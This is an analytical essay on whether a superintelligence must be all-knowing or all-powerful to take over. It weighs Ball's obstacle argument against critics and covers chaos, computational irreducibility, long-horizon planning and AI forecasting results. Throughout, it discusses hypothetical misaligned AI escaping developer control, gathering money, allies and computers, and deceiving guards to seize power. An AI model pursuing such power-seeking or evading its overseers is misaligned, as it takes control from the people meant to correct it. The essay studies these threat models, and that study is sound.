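# Does a Superintelligence Need to Be All-Knowing or All-Powerful to Be Dangerous?

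## The dispute and its terms

Many of the people who warn that artificial intelligence could end in catastrophe are thinking of a superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly every domain. In their scenarios, it pursues goals that its developers never intended, and either takes control of the world away from humans or kills them. Some critics doubt that anyone will build such a machine, and others doubt that its goals would be hostile. A third group grants both points for the sake of argument but says that even a hostile superintelligence would fail to take over, because being very intelligent is far from knowing everything or being able to do anything.

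Two pieces from March 2026 set out the disagreement directly. Dean Ball, a former senior policy adviser on AI in the Trump White House, made the critics' case in *2023*, an essay named after the year in which he first worked out his views. "Intelligence is neither omniscience nor omnipotence", he wrote, and he expected a misaligned AI that tried to take over the world to fail. Simon Lermen, who writes about AI safety, replied on the forum LessWrong on 26 March with *What if superintelligence is just weak?* He argued that an AI needs neither omniscience nor omnipotence to defeat humans, but only has to be smarter and better than they are, and perhaps not even superintelligent. He compared present AI to a tiger cub, whose owner ought to ask what it could do in a year. The grown tiger stands for a world with a billion robots, in which AI systems run the military, the media, biological laboratories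 and critical infrastructure, with perhaps some human oversight.

### What the words mean

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word for a mind that far outperforms humans at cognitive work in "virtually all domains of interest". This definition compares the mind with people and doesn't imply that it can perform any particular feat. Human-level AI, a more modest notion, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a capable person can, regardless of its speed or how many copies are running.

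An omniscient agent knows, or can work out, everything relevant, including future events. An omnipotent agent can bring about any outcome, regardless of the resources or time required. An agent has bounded capability if physics, available information, computing power, money, equipment or time limits what it can do, as would be true of any machine people could build. The definition in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) allows a superintelligence arbitrarily high cognitive ability, or arbitrarily large amounts of computing power and memory, but requires it to obey the laws of physics. Reasoning about such a machine helps identify hard limits on AI, because no less capable AI could do what it cannot.

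An AI is misaligned when it pursues goals that conflict with what its developers or users intend. A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, with which abilities, and how. Takeover means that AI systems gain control of the world's decisive resources against human wishes. Disempowerment is a broader term that means humans permanently lose meaningful influence over their future, with or without a sudden takeover. Neither takeover nor disempowerment requires extinction, since an AI could rule people without killing them.

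Much of the dispute is about the difference between absolute ability and advantage over an opponent. Absolute ability concerns which outcomes an agent can produce at all, while advantage concerns who wins when two agents want incompatible things. No program plays chess perfectly from every position, yet the best programs beat every human player. In *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, David Manheim uses chess as an example of a bounded domain, where a superhuman player is still playing chess and people can mostly follow what it does. In noughts and crosses, by contrast, two competent players always draw, so extra intelligence gives neither an advantage.

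An advantage over humans would be enough for some steps in a takeover, but others would require an absolute level of ability. In contests such as deceiving a guard or outbidding a rival, an AI would only have to be better than its opponent. For steps such as getting a factory to run or a pathogen to spread, physics and biology set the standard, and an AI that fell short of it would fail even if it came closer than any human.

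### Ball's argument

Ball writes an essay rather than a proof, but his reasoning goes into numbered steps without much strain:

1. Intelligence does not yield all the knowledge that matters. Some facts only observation or experiment can supply, and others sit with people or organisations that hide them or could not write them down.
2. Intelligence does not remove the need for capital and physical action.
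3. Taking over the world involves many steps that demand such knowledge and such resources. It also means uncovering deliberately hidden information and getting past systems and procedures with human oversight built in.
4. An AI might overcome any one of these obstacles, but it is very unlikely to overcome all of them together.
5. So a misaligned AI that attempted a takeover would very probably fail, even if nobody had put any AI-specific safeguards in its way.

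Ball uses a thought experiment to illustrate the gap between intelligence and knowledge. Imagine that Aristotle raises a newborn in ancient Greece who is guaranteed to have an adult IQ of 300, or 1,000. Ball doubts that the child would go on to invent all of modern science within a few decades. He adds that nobody can compute the outcome of some natural processes faster than the processes themselves run (computational irreducibility), and that the chipmaker TSMC depends on tacit knowledge, which its people hold collectively and no document contains. He is arguing against the view that intelligence is the only bottleneck.

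Part of the disagreement is about what "superintelligence" means. Ball defines intelligence as the ability to extract patterns from data, so a mind is smarter if it finds better patterns faster or from fewer examples. The child in Athens is a superintelligence by that definition but not by Bostrom's, because a mind that knows no chemistry does not outperform chemists at chemistry. *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously*, another reply to Ball, rejects the analogy for a related reason. The AI in question would start with much of humanity's accumulated knowledge, while the child has only what the Greeks knew. This is a good objection to the thought experiment, but it is weaker against the example of TSMC, whose most valuable knowledge is not recorded, so an AI would not start with it.

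Ball rests his confidence on the combination of obstacles, but he puts no numbers on it. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI has a 50 per cent chance of overcoming each of four obstacles. Multiplying these chances gives it about a 6 per cent chance of overcoming all four. At 90 per cent each, the figure rises to about 66 per cent. This calculation assumes that the AI gets one try at each obstacle and that the chances are independent, and neither assumption is safe. An AI persuasive enough to raise capital would probably also be good at coaxing secrets out of employees and talking its way past human checks. Companies finish projects with thousands of steps because their staff notice failures and try again. A failed takeover attempt, however, might alert people and make the next one harder.

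He also draws two conclusions of very different strength. The first is that the sentence "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" is false. It is the title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of extinction from AI. Taken literally, the sentence rules out a superintelligence that tries and fails, so a fair chance of failure is enough to refute it. Ball's second conclusion is that existential risk from AI (roughly, the risk of extinction or of some comparably permanent loss) is "highly unlikely", and he rejects bans on AI development on that ground. This conclusion requires failure to be close to certain. If a takeover attempt had a one-in-five chance of success, the book's title would be false, but governments would still have a reason for drastic measures.

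### What Ball concedes

Ball knows of no physical law that makes human learning the limit, and he strongly suspects that people will build machines more intelligent than themselves within the next decade. This forecast uses his own definition, so it does not commit him to a machine that outperforms people in nearly every domain. He had come closer to predicting such a machine in a September 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, where he put the chance of general superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90 per cent but doubted that it would be a godlike AI able to do anything instantly.

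Ball takes several dangers seriously. He writes that malicious use of AI will cause harms in the coming years, some of which might well be catastrophic, and he told Wiblin that AI-assisted bioweapons research was "a real threat model, obviously". He expects developers to go on producing misaligned systems. He also says he would support a ban on AI development if he believed that an AI could go overnight from today's knowledge to fully realised molecular nanoengineering, which means building machinery at the scale of molecules. On this point, he disagrees with Yudkowsky about what a superintelligence could do, and if he shared Yudkowsky's estimate, he would accept something like Yudkowsky's policy.

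In his later public remarks, Ball focused on disempowerment. According to *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a critical piece in the campus publication The Harvard Salient, he argued in an October 2026 lecture at Harvard for continued human primacy over world events and for clearer constraints on the power of AI systems. Ball, by then head of strategic futures at OpenAI, objected to AI systems making economic and political decisions for a complacent humanity. The argument of *2023* does not rule this out, because people who voluntarily hand over their decisions remove most of the obstacles themselves.

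### From "limited" to "not dangerous"

People often substitute a cruder argument for Ball's, that a superintelligence would not be dangerous because it would not be omnipotent. This argument is invalid because lacking omnipotence means only that there is at least one outcome the AI cannot bring about, and takeover may or may not be such an outcome. The conclusion follows only with the further premise that an AI with limited abilities could not take over.

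Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI 161 Part 2 Every Debate on AI*, describes a related error. People list things a superintelligence could not do, or bottlenecks it would face, and conclude that it would not be that different from today's AI. He rightly says that Ball does not make this mistake, because Ball states the extra premise that takeover has too many steps of too many difficult kinds. But Ball spends most of his effort showing that intelligence has limits, and gives only one paragraph to the claim that takeover lies beyond them.

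A reader commenting under Ball's essay disputed that claim. The reader argued that predicting the exact position of every river and lake on a planet 50 years ahead, one of Ball's examples, is far harder than anything a takeover would require. Human intelligence is enough to build the most advanced chipmaking machines and run the rest of the economy, so the reader concluded that Ball must be assuming AI will stall before it can do all economically relevant work. The reader agreed that AIs that stalled there would be unlikely to take over, largely because they could not sustain themselves afterwards. Ball does say he is sceptical that AI will automate the economy. If the reader is right, this is Ball's most important premise, but he mentions it only in passing, in a remark about jobs, and gives no separate argument for it.

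Lermen relies on a premise of his own, that being better than humans is enough. He imagines a future in which people have already given AI systems robots, armies and laboratories, so the systems no longer lack capital or physical reach. Takeover then looks easy, and the dispute becomes whether people would hand over so much, and how soon. Ball had told Wiblin that building AI into physical systems takes decades of investment and infrastructure. One of Lermen's readers, who otherwise thought his points were good, found it far from obvious that something well short of superintelligence could kill everyone, and doubted that control of the military and access to laboratories would guarantee the death of even most people.

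Another commenter raised a sharper objection, that Ball's reasoning would equally prove that humans cannot cause human extinction. Humans are not omniscient either. They need capital, work inside systems they cannot predict, don't know one another's secrets, and act under other people's watch. These limits do not remove the risk of nuclear war or engineered pandemics.

This objection defeats the crude argument but only partly answers Ball's own version. He concludes that catastrophe is highly unlikely, which leaves room for rare disasters, and history gives him some support, since every would-be world conqueror has failed. The comparison also depends on which humans are meant. A nuclear-armed state already owns its weapons, employs the experts and controls much of the oversight. An AI that has just escaped its developer's control is more like a few people with a laptop and no money, and for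 them Ball's obstacles are real. The objection does show that none of the obstacles is a fixed barrier. Companies, armies and intelligence services regularly overcome every one of them, so how much protection the obstacles provide depends on what the attacker starts with and what it can acquire.

### Whether anyone claims that it could "do anything"

Ball begins by saying that many people in AI safety assume a superintelligence could "do anything". He immediately qualifies this, saying that most of them are too smart to claim it literally and that it is fairer to criticize them for being vague about what a superintelligence could do.

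Superintelligence is usually defined by comparison with humans, not as unlimited knowledge or power. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) uses a human standard when it describes the leading companies' goal as AI general enough "to do anything a human can do". In September 2026 CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* collected several definitions, all of them comparative. A petition from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that wants superintelligence development halted, refers to AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The mathematician I. J. Good, writing in the 1960s, described a machine that could surpass the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Even Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, made a comparison with humans when he warned of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter and more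 capable than humans in every field", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

The stronger view appears mainly in descriptions of what other people believe. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, attributes a "God-like" picture of the technology to tech "prophets". Heninger and Johnson, who take the possibility of vastly superhuman AI seriously, also report that people often implicitly assume its power to be practically unbounded, so O'Sullivan's description may not be just a critic's caricature. Ball's evidence is Yudkowsky's claims that a superintelligence could infer relativity from a few frames of a falling apple and that it might bootstrap molecular nanoengineering from a nucleic acid sequence. These claims are about particular feats, though extreme ones. Lermen accepts that Ball may be right to reject them but denies that the case for danger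 depends on them.

Ball has a stronger case when he mocks the inference that an AI will of course manage something because it is superintelligent. Whether that inference is sound depends on the task. People already build chip factories, steal industrial secrets and win elections, so a system that outdoes them at every cognitive part of the work should manage these too, given comparable money and labor. But no human has ever come close to determining the course of a particular river decades before it exists. For a feat like that, a comparison with humans can't show whether a superintelligence would succeed, and one has to ask whether the feat is possible at all.

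## What cannot be predicted, and what that does to planning

A forecast of a river's course can fail because the forecaster knows the planet's present state too roughly, which is the problem chaos theory deals with. It can also fail when the forecaster knows that state perfectly but can't compute the outcome before it happens, which is the problem computational irreducibility describes. Both limits apply to any intelligence, however great. Whether a takeover would depend on such forecasts is a separate question.

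### Chaos

In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially, so long-range prediction fails. Jeffrey Heninger worked out an example for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, using the three round disks at the top of a pinball table. In his simplified version, the board is flat and frictionless, and the ball keeps a constant speed and turns only when it hits a disk. Each disk has a radius R of 2 centimetres, and the gap L between neighbouring disks is 5 centimetres. The player wants to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

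Suppose two balls approach a disk on parallel paths, a tiny distance u apart. Because the disk is round, they strike it at slightly different points. Seen from the disk's centre, those points differ by an angle of at least u/R. A ball leaves the disk at the same angle at which it arrived, so the two outgoing paths differ in direction by twice as much, at least 2u/R. The balls then travel at least the distance L before they meet another disk, and by then they are at least 2Lu/R apart. With Heninger's measurements 2L/R equals 5, so the uncertainty grows about fivefold at every bounce:

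u(n) = u(0) × 5ⁿ

If the initial error is 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the diameter of an atom, twelve bounces multiply it by 5¹², or roughly 244 million, to 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball predicted to hit the centre of the next disk would miss it entirely. Launching the ball more precisely does not solve the problem. Under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, a more exact position means a less exact velocity, and the prediction then fails after a similar number of bounces.

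Better instruments extend the prediction by only a few bounces. An error of a tenth of a millimetre grows to 2 centimetres after 3.3 bounces. If the launch is a thousand times more precise, the error takes 7.6 bounces to reach that size. Another thousandfold improvement, which reaches the scale of the atom, raises this to 11.9. Because the error grows fivefold with each bounce, each factor of a thousand adds log 1000 / log 5, or about 4.3 bounces.

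Heninger and Johnson conclude that chaos limits some abilities of any intelligence. A superintelligence might predict the ball better than people can after eight bounces, because it could design sharper cameras or smoother disks, but a few bounces later it would be unable to predict the ball either. It could do only slightly better than people at a task like this, because the task is too hard for anyone.

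Weather is the standard real example of something that cannot be predicted far ahead. *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models* (2024) describes how the errors of physics-based models grow for about two weeks and then level off. After that, a forecast is no better than the historical average for the season, or than assuming today's weather will persist. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) traces the two-week figure to work by Charney and colleagues, although people usually credit later work by Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist behind the "butterfly effect".

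The 2025 paper also challenges the two-week limit. It reports accurate "hindcasts", which are forecasts of weather that has already happened, to at least 33 days. The researchers used machine learning to adjust the starting conditions until the model's errors shrank. This shows that some starting conditions keep the model accurate for a month, but a forecaster can't find them this way without already knowing what the weather will do. AI weather models also may not reproduce the atmosphere's chaos. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) discusses whether the missing butterfly effect is a feature or a bug of accurate AI models. If errors grow more slowly in the model than in the atmosphere, a month of accurate hindcasts may overstate how predictable the weather is. Even if the result holds up, it only moves the limit from two weeks to about five, which wouldn't help a plan that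 depends on predicting next year's storms.

Some things about chaotic systems are still predictable. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Athens on a given day next July, but July will almost certainly be drier than January. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable, and that a superintelligence might be better than people at finding them. They add that in messier systems the statistics drift unpredictably or depend on how the system started.

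They suspect, but don't claim to have shown, that human brains are partly like this, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to gain precise, long-term control over a person. Even if it's true, it would protect people less than it seems to. Fraudsters can't foresee how a particular victim will respond to every message either, so they write to thousands of people, or watch how one person reacts and adjust.

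### Computational irreducibility

Ball imagines a planet with mountain ranges but no water, which is about to gain an atmosphere and rain. A superintelligent AI sees the map and has to say exactly where the water will lie in 50 years. Ball thinks it would have to wait like everyone else. He takes the idea from the scientist Stephen Wolfram, who holds that for many processes, the only way to learn the outcome is to run them or simulate every step.

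Wolfram's best-known examples are cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change colour by a fixed rule about their neighbours. Some of these rules produce patterns so irregular that nobody has found a formula for the colour of a distant cell, though anyone can work out the colour by applying the rule enough times. For a simple planetary orbit, by contrast, a formula gives the planet's position a century ahead without calculating the positions in between. *The Structure of Opacity*, an essay on the limits of explanation, describes this as the difference between finding a law and running it.

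This obstacle is different from chaos. With perfect data, the pinball's path can be calculated using school geometry. The first row of a cellular automaton is known perfectly from the start, but finding a later row still requires computing every row in between.

If Wolfram's claim is right, intelligence can't always replace computation. Mathematicians have proved results of this kind for certain formal systems. For most natural processes, his claim is a conjecture, supported mainly by the fact that nobody has found a shortcut.

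Irreducibility sets a minimum number of steps, but a machine that performs those steps faster than nature does will still finish sooner. Geologists already simulate thousands of years of erosion in far less time, because they leave out most of the detail. Ball's argument also requires that no simulation could leave out the detail and still place every river exactly. He is probably right, but largely because of chaos rather than irreducibility. One fallen boulder could send a young stream down the other side of a ridge, and no map shows every boulder.

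Irreducibility also concerns exact answers. Water runs down valleys and collects in basins, so anyone with the map could mark the most likely places for rivers and lakes. Ball rules out such an approximate answer in his example, but a planner can often use one. Someone choosing a site for a town only needs to know which ground will stay dry. Irreducibility would block a takeover only if some necessary step depended on an exact answer that nobody could compute in time, and Ball names no such step.

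### Planning without long-range forecasts

Heninger raises an objection to his own example, that some people are far better at pinball than others. He explains that skilled players catch the ball with the flippers and send it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to them, which keeps it away from the part of the board where its motion is chaotic. He takes this as support for his view that an agent who can't predict a system can't plan to perform consistently well in it.

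But his example supports the opposite conclusion. These players perform consistently well, even though none of them could predict a thirteenth bounce. The calculation shows a limit on how far ahead anyone can forecast the ball's path among the disks, but a good score depends very little on that forecast.

A planner can also limit the effects of chaos by correcting errors before they grow. The formula u(n) = u(0) × 5ⁿ assumes that nobody touches the ball. If a device observed the ball after every bounce and put it back on course to within a tenth of a millimetre, the error would reach only about half a millimetre before the next correction, far short of 2 centimetres. Engineers use similarly fast feedback to hold the turbulent plasma in experimental fusion reactors. The controllers don't have to be very intelligent, because they act before the system has time to diverge. Managers do something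 similar when they revise a budget every quarter.

However, feedback requires continual observation and repeated action, which are difficult for an AI that is hiding or has lost its connection. People can also respond to what they notice, as a bank does when it freezes strange transfers. They can make themselves harder to predict, as guards do when they vary their rounds. Heninger suspects that pinball designers do something similar, since some of the safe ramps release extra balls after a few uses. Chaos is therefore a strong reason to doubt a plan that runs without adjustment, such as a long chain of manipulations in which every person has to react as foreseen, but a much weaker reason to doubt one that the planner keeps adjusting.

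Some plans need hardly any forecasting because they work in many different futures. An insurer makes money without knowing whose house will burn down. Similarly, an AI that wanted power could gather money, allies and access to computers without knowing which crisis would make them useful.

Opponents face the same limits on prediction, just as generals on both sides of a war can't foresee the weather three weeks ahead. Luck helps the weaker side in a single contest by bringing the odds closer to even, but a small advantage adds up over many contests. A player with a 53 per cent chance of winning each round has about a 97 per cent chance of winning most of 1,000 independent rounds. However, a takeover may not offer that many rounds, and one exposed attempt could prevent any more.

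The argument from chaos, like Ball's list of obstacles, applies equally to people, yet people have reached the moon and eradicated smallpox. So to show that the ceiling is close to the human level, one would also need evidence that people already exploit most of the predictability in the world.

### Barak and Edelman on long horizons

In 2022 the computer scientists Barak and Edelman offered evidence of roughly this kind in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They assume that an AI will far outperform all of today's humans across many fields, and they accept for the sake of argument that some AI will be able to carry out strategies lasting years. But they deny that such an AI would have an insurmountable advantage.

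The argument depends on how soon people can judge an AI's work. An AI has a short-term goal if it aims at a result that people can evaluate on its own merits, such as a piece of software, a bridge design or a win at chess. It has a long-term goal if it aims at an outcome such as raising a company's value over a decade or taking over the world. Nobody can assess a strategy for such a goal with confidence until it has played out.

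Barak and Edelman then argue that the contest would be between AIs with long-term goals and humans aided by AIs with short-term goals, though people usually picture AI against humanity as it is now. Future humans would have their own AI tools to write code, look for intruders and prove that critical software is secure. Humans would lose control only if AIs with long-term goals were so superior in several key domains that nobody could compete without one.

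Barak and Edelman expect skill to help less the further ahead a forecast looks. A sophisticated weather model easily beats a simple rule of thumb for tomorrow. For a date next month, both do about equally well, and extra computing power is wasted. Barak and Edelman expect the same pattern in business and politics, because so many people, each hard to predict, affect the outcome. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to skip questions that are nearly mechanical or too unpredictable, and to work on those in between, where effort can improve the forecast.

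Barak and Edelman imagine two rival companies that both have AI engineers and advisers, but one has a human chief executive and the other an AI. An adviser can recommend selling a product at a loss to win market share, and the human can check that reasoning. The AI chief executive would be worth having only if it found strategies that nobody could explain so briefly, like a queen sacrifice in chess that is justified by an enormous tree of moves and countermoves. Barak and Edelman think the world is too noisy for such strategies to work, and that sensible boards would not follow them blindly.

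Barak and Edelman also cite data from Dal Bó and colleagues on Swedish men's scores in the army's cognitive tests, which have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. Doctors averaged 7.4, economists 7.0, chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees 6.7, members of parliament 6.4 and mayors 6.2. The chief executives earned three times as much as the doctors despite their lower scores. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent, about three standard deviations above the mean, but the chief executives averaged only 0.85 standard deviations above it.

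The figures show that companies and voters choose leaders for qualities besides intelligence, but they are poor evidence about what more intelligence would achieve in the job. Selection alone could explain the doctors' lead, because medical schools choose students by their academic results and boards don't choose chief executives that way. Among chief executives, the average score rises from 5.8 in companies with 10 to 24 employees to 6.2 in medium-sized ones and 6.7 in the largest, and pay rises with it. So within one long-horizon occupation, higher scores go with larger responsibilities, which fits the thesis badly. All these groups also lie within about one standard deviation of each other, which is a narrow base for conclusions about a machine far outside the human range.

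The thought experiment also has a weakness, because it doesn't consider an adviser who is nearly always right. A human chief executive who approves every recommendation from such an adviser has formal authority but very little control. One commenter on the essay objected that an AI would need only one working strategy beyond human understanding, whereas the essay's title rules out all such strategies. That is a fair objection to the title, but Barak and Edelman say explicitly that they claim only to be more likely right than wrong.

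### What has changed in AI training

Several of their premises are about how developers would train AI, and some of these are now out of date. In 2022 they could write that reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and training strengthens those that lead to reward, had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. Since 2024, developers have routinely used it to train language models on mathematics, programming and multi-step computer tasks.

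This undermines a reassurance in the essay. Barak and Edelman expected developers to train powerful systems on short-term objectives, such as predicting the next word, and argued that long-term goals would not reliably emerge from them. They used GPT-3, an early language model, as an example. After a few repetitions of "blah", another "blah" is very easy to predict, so a system that maximized its total score would accept a few bad predictions and then repeat the word forever. GPT-3 doesn't do this, because its training rewarded one word at a time. Developers no longer keep to such short objectives. Reinforcement learning on a long task scores the result as a whole, so it can strengthen an early step that looks useless at the time but helps an hour later. Such tasks are still much shorter than goals that take years, and training on them does not show that systems acquire lasting goals of their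 own.

Barak and Edelman also argued that the training signal fades exponentially as tasks get longer. If every step carries a 1 per cent risk of a fatal mistake, a system completes 100 steps about 37 per cent of the time and 1,000 steps about 0.004 per cent of the time, so it almost never gets a reward to learn from. The mathematics is correct, but the risk per step isn't fixed. At 0.1 per cent, the system completes 1,000 steps about 37 per cent of the time. A system that is ten times more reliable can therefore handle tasks ten times as long, whereas in pinball a thousandfold improvement in precision adds four bounces. Long tasks are difficult because errors accumulate, and a system that notices its errors can often repair them.

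METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In March 2025 it reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached about an hour. Later models have much longer time horizons. These results make it hard to argue that AI can't sustain long work. They are weaker evidence against Barak and Edelman's main thesis, because METR's tasks are mostly software problems with a definite solution that a program can check. An AI could excel at them without being any good at setting a company's strategy for the next ten years.

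The essay's distinction between AI with short-term goals and AI with long-term goals has also become less clear in practice. Barak and Edelman wrote that short-term systems could not, by design, have the goal of taking over the world, though in a footnote they allowed that training might produce long-term goals by accident. Companies now sell the same general model as an adviser, a programmer and an agent that works on its own for hours. Humans aided by AI may therefore be relying on systems very similar to the one they are trying to contain. As a remedy, the essay proposes building or extracting powerful systems restricted to short horizons, and recent training methods do not make that impossible.

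### Forecasting as a test

Forecasting tournaments test the claim of diminishing returns more directly, because they score predictions about the same noisy world that a strategist has to deal with. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The questions included the price of Brent crude and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a ship's passengers. Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. But the people who enter the cup are not necessarily the best human forecasters, and its questions cover only about the next four months.

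Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison, in which a team of the ten best AI systems competes with ten professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the AI team's average score per question against the professionals, where zero would be a draw:

| Season | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
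| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The difference in summer 2026 is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals each still beat every AI system. The best humans and the best AI are therefore roughly level, after AI closed a large gap in a year.

Other comparisons give similar but more disputed results. ForecastBench compares AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. *AIA Forecaster* (November 2025) reported a system that matched superforecasters on this benchmark but did worse than the consensus of prediction markets on a harder set of questions. Combining the system's forecasts with the consensus gave better results than the consensus alone, so the forecasts contained information that the consensus lacked.

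In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the gap had probably closed. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores date from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that most questions resolved so far are those with the shortest horizons. The company has an obvious interest, but both points are sound, and the one about horizons matters more here. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, also warns against trusting claims of parity based on questions whose answers were already known, because the answers can leak into what the AI sees.

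The AI systems seem to succeed mainly because they do so much research. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that a language model can do in half an hour the analysis that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He thinks AI judgement is generally worse than human judgement, but that judgement matters less than he used to believe, since people often use it in place of analysis they have no time for. Over a few months, fast information processing has been enough to match professionals, which is a problem for Barak and Edelman, who expected it to bring little advantage in uncertain matters.

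AI forecasters can also retry the same problem, an advantage that Barak and Edelman thought impossible outside games. They argued that a chess program can return to an earlier position and try something else, while a system acting in the real world can't. Forecasting companies now give an AI only the information available on some past date, let it predict what followed, and repeat this with different instructions as often as they like. This only partly substitutes for replaying the world, because an archive can't show what would have happened if the AI had acted.

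No one knows whether AI will go far beyond human forecasters or level off near them. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, by Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, sets out the disagreement. Daniel Reeves expects AI to level off. In a 2010 study, he and his co-authors found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3 per cent for sports results and 6 per cent for cinema takings, which suggests that most of the remaining uncertainty cannot be reduced.

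Alexander, who puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best humans at about 70 per cent, replies that the percentages from sports prediction mislead. Knowing the teams' records improved on the crudest model by 0.8 percentage points, and the market added another 0.4, or half as much again. He also notes that leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams equal, because nobody would watch a contest with a certain result. This makes sport a bad guide to conflicts in which nobody has tried to match the sides.

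Most of these tournaments also leave out the forecasts a planner needs, which are about what will happen if it takes a certain action. A question about who will win an election doesn't test that. Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier and found the AIs of the time significantly worse at them. The experts he spoke to there believed that AI was still worse at them than top superforecasters. They are experimenting with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

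AI's ability to forecast several years ahead is almost untested, because competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough. In a suggestive 2015 study of people, recounted by the Hindustan Times, Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Suppose an AI became as much better than superforecasters as they are than ordinary forecasters. If that improvement again added 240 days, as better measurement adds a fixed number of days in a chaotic system, the AI would be equally reliable about 540 days ahead. If it instead multiplied the horizon by five again, the AI would be equally reliable 1,500 days ahead, or about four years. A single comparison can't show which rule holds.

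## Knowledge that takes experiments to get

Besides making forecasts, a planner has to know how the world works now. An AI could learn some of this by reasoning about data that people have already collected, but the rest requires new observations or experiments. People disagree sharply about how much reasoning alone can reveal, and one of the boldest claims for it concerns a falling apple.

### Yudkowsky's apple

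Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) is a short story set in a world where the average IQ is 140. Stars begin to flicker, one change per second, and people realise that the flickers encode a picture. It takes about a month and a half to arrive, and the next one comes ten years later. In between, physicists and code-breakers study the first picture thoroughly enough to work out what kind of space its objects might occupy. From the third picture, they learn how the objects accelerate. Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently.

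He then claims that a "Bayesian superintelligence" watching through a webcam would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, "as a hypothesis" by the third frame of a falling apple. (A Bayesian reasoner gives each hypothesis a probability and revises it as evidence comes in.) Relativity might not be the dominant hypothesis, but the AI would be directly considering it. It might guess the theory from the first frame if it also saw a bent blade of grass. He doesn't say that the AI would know relativity to be true, so Ball's statement that it could "infer" the theory is stronger than the original.

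The third frame matters because two frames give only a speed. If the apple is at heights x₁, x₂ and x₃ in three frames, each a time t apart, its acceleration is

a = (x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁) / t²

This is a single value, and checking whether the acceleration stays constant takes a fourth frame.

Yudkowsky accepts that finite data limits what anyone can learn. On average, one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question, can rule out at most half of the remaining probability. Ten bits can therefore single out one of about 1,000 equally likely hypotheses, and twenty bits one of about a million. An uncompressed webcam frame contains several million bits, so this limit alone does not rule out the claim. But reaching the limit would take infinite computing power, because his ideal reasoner considers every hypothesis that a computer could express. Yudkowsky would bet, though not at extreme odds, that no superintelligence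 will come close to it.

### A physicist's reply

titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, replied in *Could a Superintelligence Deduce General Relativity from a Falling Apple?* (2023). He takes Yudkowsky to mean that the AI would rank Newton's law of gravity near the top of its list after three frames, and would think relativity fairly likely after one frame of an apple and one of grass. He admits that other readings are possible. But a monkey at a typewriter could write down Newton's equation without having deduced it, he says, and what matters is whether the AI could use what it learned from the frames to achieve anything.

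He grants that the AI could learn a lot at first. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the points near its centre move further across the image than those at its edge, which suggests that it is a solid, three-dimensional object. A few more frames suggest that it falls with constant acceleration. After that, new frames add very little, just as a 400-megapixel camera is no better than a toy one if the lens cap is on. Yudkowsky makes a similar point when he says that a redundant message carries no more information than its compressed version, so they disagree mainly about how much the AI could learn from a falling apple.

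Newton's law says that masses attract each other, but a video of two falling apples seems to show the opposite. Both apples fall at the same rate, and neither moves towards the other. titotal takes two apples of 0.1 kilograms each, half a metre apart. The force between them is

F = Gm₁m₂ / r² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

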